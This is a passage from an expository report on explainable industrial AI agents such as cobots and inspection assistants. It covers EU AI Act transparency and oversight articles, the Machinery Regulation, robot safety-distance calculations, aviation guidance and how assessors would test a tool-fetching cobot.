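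Most of this list concerns what is happening now and what will happen next. A cobot with a behaviour tree could provide this information by displaying its current and next steps. The fitter would need the reason for a step only if it surprised him. This is a conceptual proposal, not a survey of operators, but it suggests that a readable plan may be more useful on the shop floor than a full account of the agent's reasoning.

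Angulo and colleagues also cite research that traces quality defects caused by people to three main sources: a lack of suitable guidelines, gaps in training, and documentation that is not available on the production line. A readable knowledge base could help with all three, even if nobody asks the agent to explain itself. For example, a fitter who has forgotten the torque for a bolt could look it up in the same knowledge base that the cobot uses. A manufacturer could measure the benefit by counting defects before and after introducing the knowledge base.

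Questionnaires about industrial robots focus more on physical behaviour than on explanation. George Charalambous and colleagues published a ten-item trust scale for such robots in 2016. Its items cover how the robot moves and how fast it picks things up, whether people feel safe working with it, and whether the robot and its gripper seem reliable. No item covers job security or whether the robot explains its decisions. Both may still matter to workers, since a questionnaire can only measure the topics it includes. But if a gripper often drops parts, a clear explanation of why it chose them is unlikely to make up for that.

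Explanations can conflict with safety. Leesakul and colleagues warn that exchanging information with a robot can cause mental strain, because people can process only so much at a time, and that supervising several robots adds to the strain. A message that helps an inspector at a desk could distract a fitter whose hands are near a moving robot arm. The heatmaps that helped Siemens workers inspect electronic products avoided this problem because those workers were already looking at images.

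Workers may also object to what an agent knows about them. Leesakul and colleagues point out that robots that monitor tasks can become tools for surveillance. A system like Teaming.AI has to record an operator's movements to warn him of danger. If it stores them in a readable form, he can check and correct the record, but his manager can also see that he took 41 minutes over a job that usually takes 33. Readable rules can also raise concerns about job security, because an experienced operator who helps write them gives the company a lasting record of some of the knowledge that makes him hard to replace. A survey that covered only the clarity of the agent's explanations would miss both concerns.

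## What regulators and certifiers accept as evidence

Galetić and Nottle expect readable knowledge to make an agent easier to certify, but European law supports this only indirectly. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Machinery Regulation requires an agent to be interpretable by construction. Both require manufacturers to give people usable information about what the agent does, but leave the choice of model to the manufacturer. Some provisions make approval simpler for an agent that works from hand-written rules, but they do so because the agent doesn't learn, and they would apply equally if nobody could read the rules.

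### Interpreting and overriding: Articles 13 and 14

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as *high-risk*. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A *deployer* is the person or organisation that uses the system in its work, so in a factory it is normally the employer, not the fitter. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The manufacturer must therefore describe an explanation feature if there is one, but doesn't seem to be obliged to build one.

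The manufacturer of a blade-inspection assistant could therefore meet Article 13 by using a concept bottleneck and listing the concepts and their weights. If it used an opaque network instead, it could provide heatmaps, the error rate for each type of crack and a warning about unusually dull surfaces. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, but it requires the instructions to be correct, so a manual that presented a heatmap as the network's actual reasoning could be challenged.

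Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This comes close to requiring calibrated trust, but the article sets no test for it. Nor does the article require inherent interpretability, since the interpretation tools it allows for can be post-hoc and a stop button works equally well on a black box.

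Showing people a model's weights might help a manufacturer satisfy Article 13 while making the oversight required by Article 14 less effective. In two of the apartment experiments, people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large errors.

### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. One is to have a use listed in Annex III. The annex includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. An AI adviser in a power station's control room could qualify if it served as a safety component. So could a camera system like Teaming.AI's, if a company used its records to assess operators' performance.

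The other way is to be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, where European product law requires an independent assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that safety components include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation, convenience or quality control. A program that only decides which tool a fitter needs next could therefore be excluded, while one that decides whether a hand is in the robot arm's path would count as a safety component.

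The blade-inspection assistant probably fits neither description, even though a missed crack could endanger passengers. It is not a component of the blade or of a machine, and inspecting aircraft parts is not one of the Annex III uses. If so, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to its manufacturer, and the aircraft maker would have to justify its use under aviation rules.

The Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, so they moved machinery to a part of the Act's Annex I where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead use *delegated acts*, a form of secondary legislation, to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that "reflect" those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes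 in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them, which leaves these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its existing requirements for machines that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
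| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for other products such as lifts, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

A cobot falls under the Machinery Regulation, so its date is 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until then, its manufacturer must still meet that regulation's own requirements, which already cover some of the same topics.

Two details of the Omnibus concern readable systems more directly. Assessors who want to work under the AI Act must state which technologies they are competent to assess, and symbolic and knowledge-based systems have their own code. The code identifies who may assess such a system but doesn't make the assessment easier. The second detail reduces the work for developers who don't train a model, because the Act's data quality requirements then apply only to their test data. This helps engineers who write rules by hand,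 but not those who train a readable decision tree, because they still have training data to document.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, six categories need assessment by a third party. This third party is a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Most of the six categories are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the two that concern AI, which are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

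Suppose three cobots each stop when a hand is in the way. The first uses a laser scanner and a hand-written rule, the second uses an opaque neural network that processes camera images, and the third uses a concept bottleneck with the concept "hand in path". The first cobot's safety function uses no machine learning, so it falls outside these two categories. Its scanner belongs to a less strict group, in which the manufacturer can declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The second and third cobots both use machine learning for safety, so both could need a notified body, and the third's readable concept doesn't change its category.

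Some machines that use machine learning could need an independent assessment because the meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the EU Machinery Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. A network that learned from images before delivery and no longer changes doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but regulators may read the term more broadly. Four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the two categories that use the term by at least 24 months, partly because their meaning was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial for such machines. The associations later dropped the request without giving reasons.

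Official guidance is coming but will not be binding. A group was still writing the guide to the Regulation in April 2026, with one subgroup working on AI, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants at the meeting were also concerned that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements.

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, comes close to requiring a readable agent. Where relevant, a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Unlike Article 13, this requirement concerns the people beside the machine, including those who maintain and clean it. It applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour "or logic" that can operate with varying levels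 of autonomy. This is broader than the wording for third-party assessment because it doesn't mention machine learning. It might cover a robot whose stored rules change with experience, like the Barcelona robot that revises which runs it classes as typical.

The requirement is one of the ergonomic principles, next to those on work rate and posture, and concerns whether operators can understand the message. A cobot could display "I am fetching the torque driver because step 14 needs it" from its task plan, or a language model could write the same sentence without access to the plan. Operators could understand both messages, but only the first would be faithful by design. To reject the second, an assessor would need another ground, for example that a false reason could endanger the operator.

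The Regulation sets three further conditions for the control systems of such machines:

- The system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

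A readable knowledge base could define the task as a list of permitted actions, and a log of its facts and rules would be easier to examine than a log of a network's internal numbers. But the Regulation doesn't prescribe a format for the log, and it limits the log's purpose to demonstrating conformity when an authority asks, so the log isn't meant to explain anything to the fitter.

The Regulation restricts one supposed advantage of readable knowledge, that workers can edit it. The control system must prevent operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to danger. For example, if a rule requires a part to cool for five minutes before the cobot hands it over, a fitter must not be able to shorten this to two. Under Recital 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee can also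 count as a substantial modification if it increases a risk and calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever made the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment. A manufacturer would therefore have to separate the rules that workers may edit, such as where tools belong, from those that protect people.

### Speed, force and distance

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to design out hazards or minimise the risks, then to add protection against the risks that remain, and only then to inform users about any that are left. An explanation belongs to the last step, so it can't replace a guard. Protective devices must prevent moving parts from starting while someone is within reach and prevent anyone from reaching the parts while they move. If a component of the device fails, the parts must stop or be unable to start.

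For industrial robots, the more detailed requirements are in the international standard ISO 10218, which has one part on the robot and another on the complete installation. The 2025 edition takes in methods for shared workspaces from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. One of them, *speed and separation monitoring*, keeps enough distance between person and robot for the robot to stop in time. In simplified form, the distance is

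S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + margin

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system needs to react, t_s is the time the robot needs to stop, and d_s is the distance the robot travels while stopping. The margin allows for an outstretched arm and measurement errors. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving at 0.5, with invented values of 0.1 seconds to react, 0.3 seconds and 0.08 metres to stop, and a margin of 0.2 metres, S = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.97 metres. Slowing the arm or improving its brakes reduces S, but the formula has no term for how well the fitter understands the robot.

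Another method, *power and force limiting*, allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press against or strike each part of a person's body. Engineers check this by measuring force and pressure on the installed robot. The result depends on what the gripper holds, because a countersink concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a rubber mallet.

If a cobot moves faster when it classifies its tool as blunt, a wrong classification could injure someone, so the classifier becomes a safety component. If the cobot always moves slowly enough for the sharpest tool on the rack, the same mistake only wastes time. The second design is slower, but the manufacturer has much less to prove.

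Readable plans still have some legal relevance to physical safety. The Regulation requires manufacturers to address both the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working with a machine. A display of the arm's next movement might reduce that stress, though a manufacturer would need evidence from operators to show that it did.

### Explainability in aviation

The Machinery Regulation covers a cobot that helps build an aircraft wing, but it doesn't cover aircraft. The wing has to meet aviation rules, so the aircraft maker must show that the finished part conforms to the approved design, no matter how clearly the cobot explains its choice of drill.

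The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability for different readers in its guidance on machine learning, last expanded in 2024. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to understand how a system produces its results and to reconstruct what happened. *Operational explainability* is for end users such as pilots, who need sufficiently detailed information that is relevant to the decision, early enough to act on it. This resembles Galetić and Nottle's distinction between readers who have weeks and readers who have seconds. The guidance covers neural networks, so it doesn't require systems to be interpretable by construction.

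EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it opened a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness to public comment. In July 2026 the Omnibus also amended the EU's civil aviation regulation. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this amendment as a technical correction. The amendment adds the same paragraph to seven articles, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, so they should influence future aviation rules. The amendment does not set a standard of explanation that a manufacturer could certify against.

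### Assessing a cobot that fetches tools

Suppose a notified body, or the manufacturer's own safety engineer, has to assess a cobot that recognises tools by camera, chooses them by rules in a readable knowledge base, and brings them to a fitter. The table shows how far the knowledge base would help with the assessment.

| Question for the assessor | What the knowledge base supplies | What testing still has to show |
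|---|---|---|
| Which tool will it fetch? | The tool for each step and the rule that selects it | How often the camera identifies worn, dirty or half-hidden tools correctly |
| Will it stay within its task? | The permitted actions and locations | That the controller blocks everything else |
| When will it stop for a person? | The condition for stopping | How reliably the sensors detect a hand, and how far the arm travels before it stops |
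| How hard can it hit someone? | The stored limits on speed and force | The force and pressure measured with each tool in the gripper |
| Why did it do that? | A record of the facts and rules | That the controller made its decision from those facts and rules |
| Will the fitter notice a mistake? | The wording of the message | Whether fitters reject wrong tools under normal time pressure |

Assessors need different methods for the two columns. A program can check readable rules in every possible case. If ten yes-or-no conditions determine whether the arm may move, the program can list every combination and confirm that none allows movement while "hand in path" is true. Nobody can list everything a camera might see, so the assessor has to test a sample. If the system detects a hand in n independent trials without a miss, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about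 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one hand in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and the trials must represent the gloves, lighting and postures of the real workshop.

The knowledge base also makes later changes quicker to assess. If an engineer adds a rule, the program can repeat the logical check in seconds. But if the manufacturer replaces the camera, the assessor may need all 3,000 trials again, even though the knowledge base is unchanged.

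The assessor could also use the knowledge base to identify which parts of the cobot matter for safety. If no rule about speed, force or stopping refers to a tool's name, the tool classifier might not need assessment as a safety component. The assessor would then have to confirm that the controller cannot use the classifier's output in any other way, by examining the software and wiring as well as the rules.
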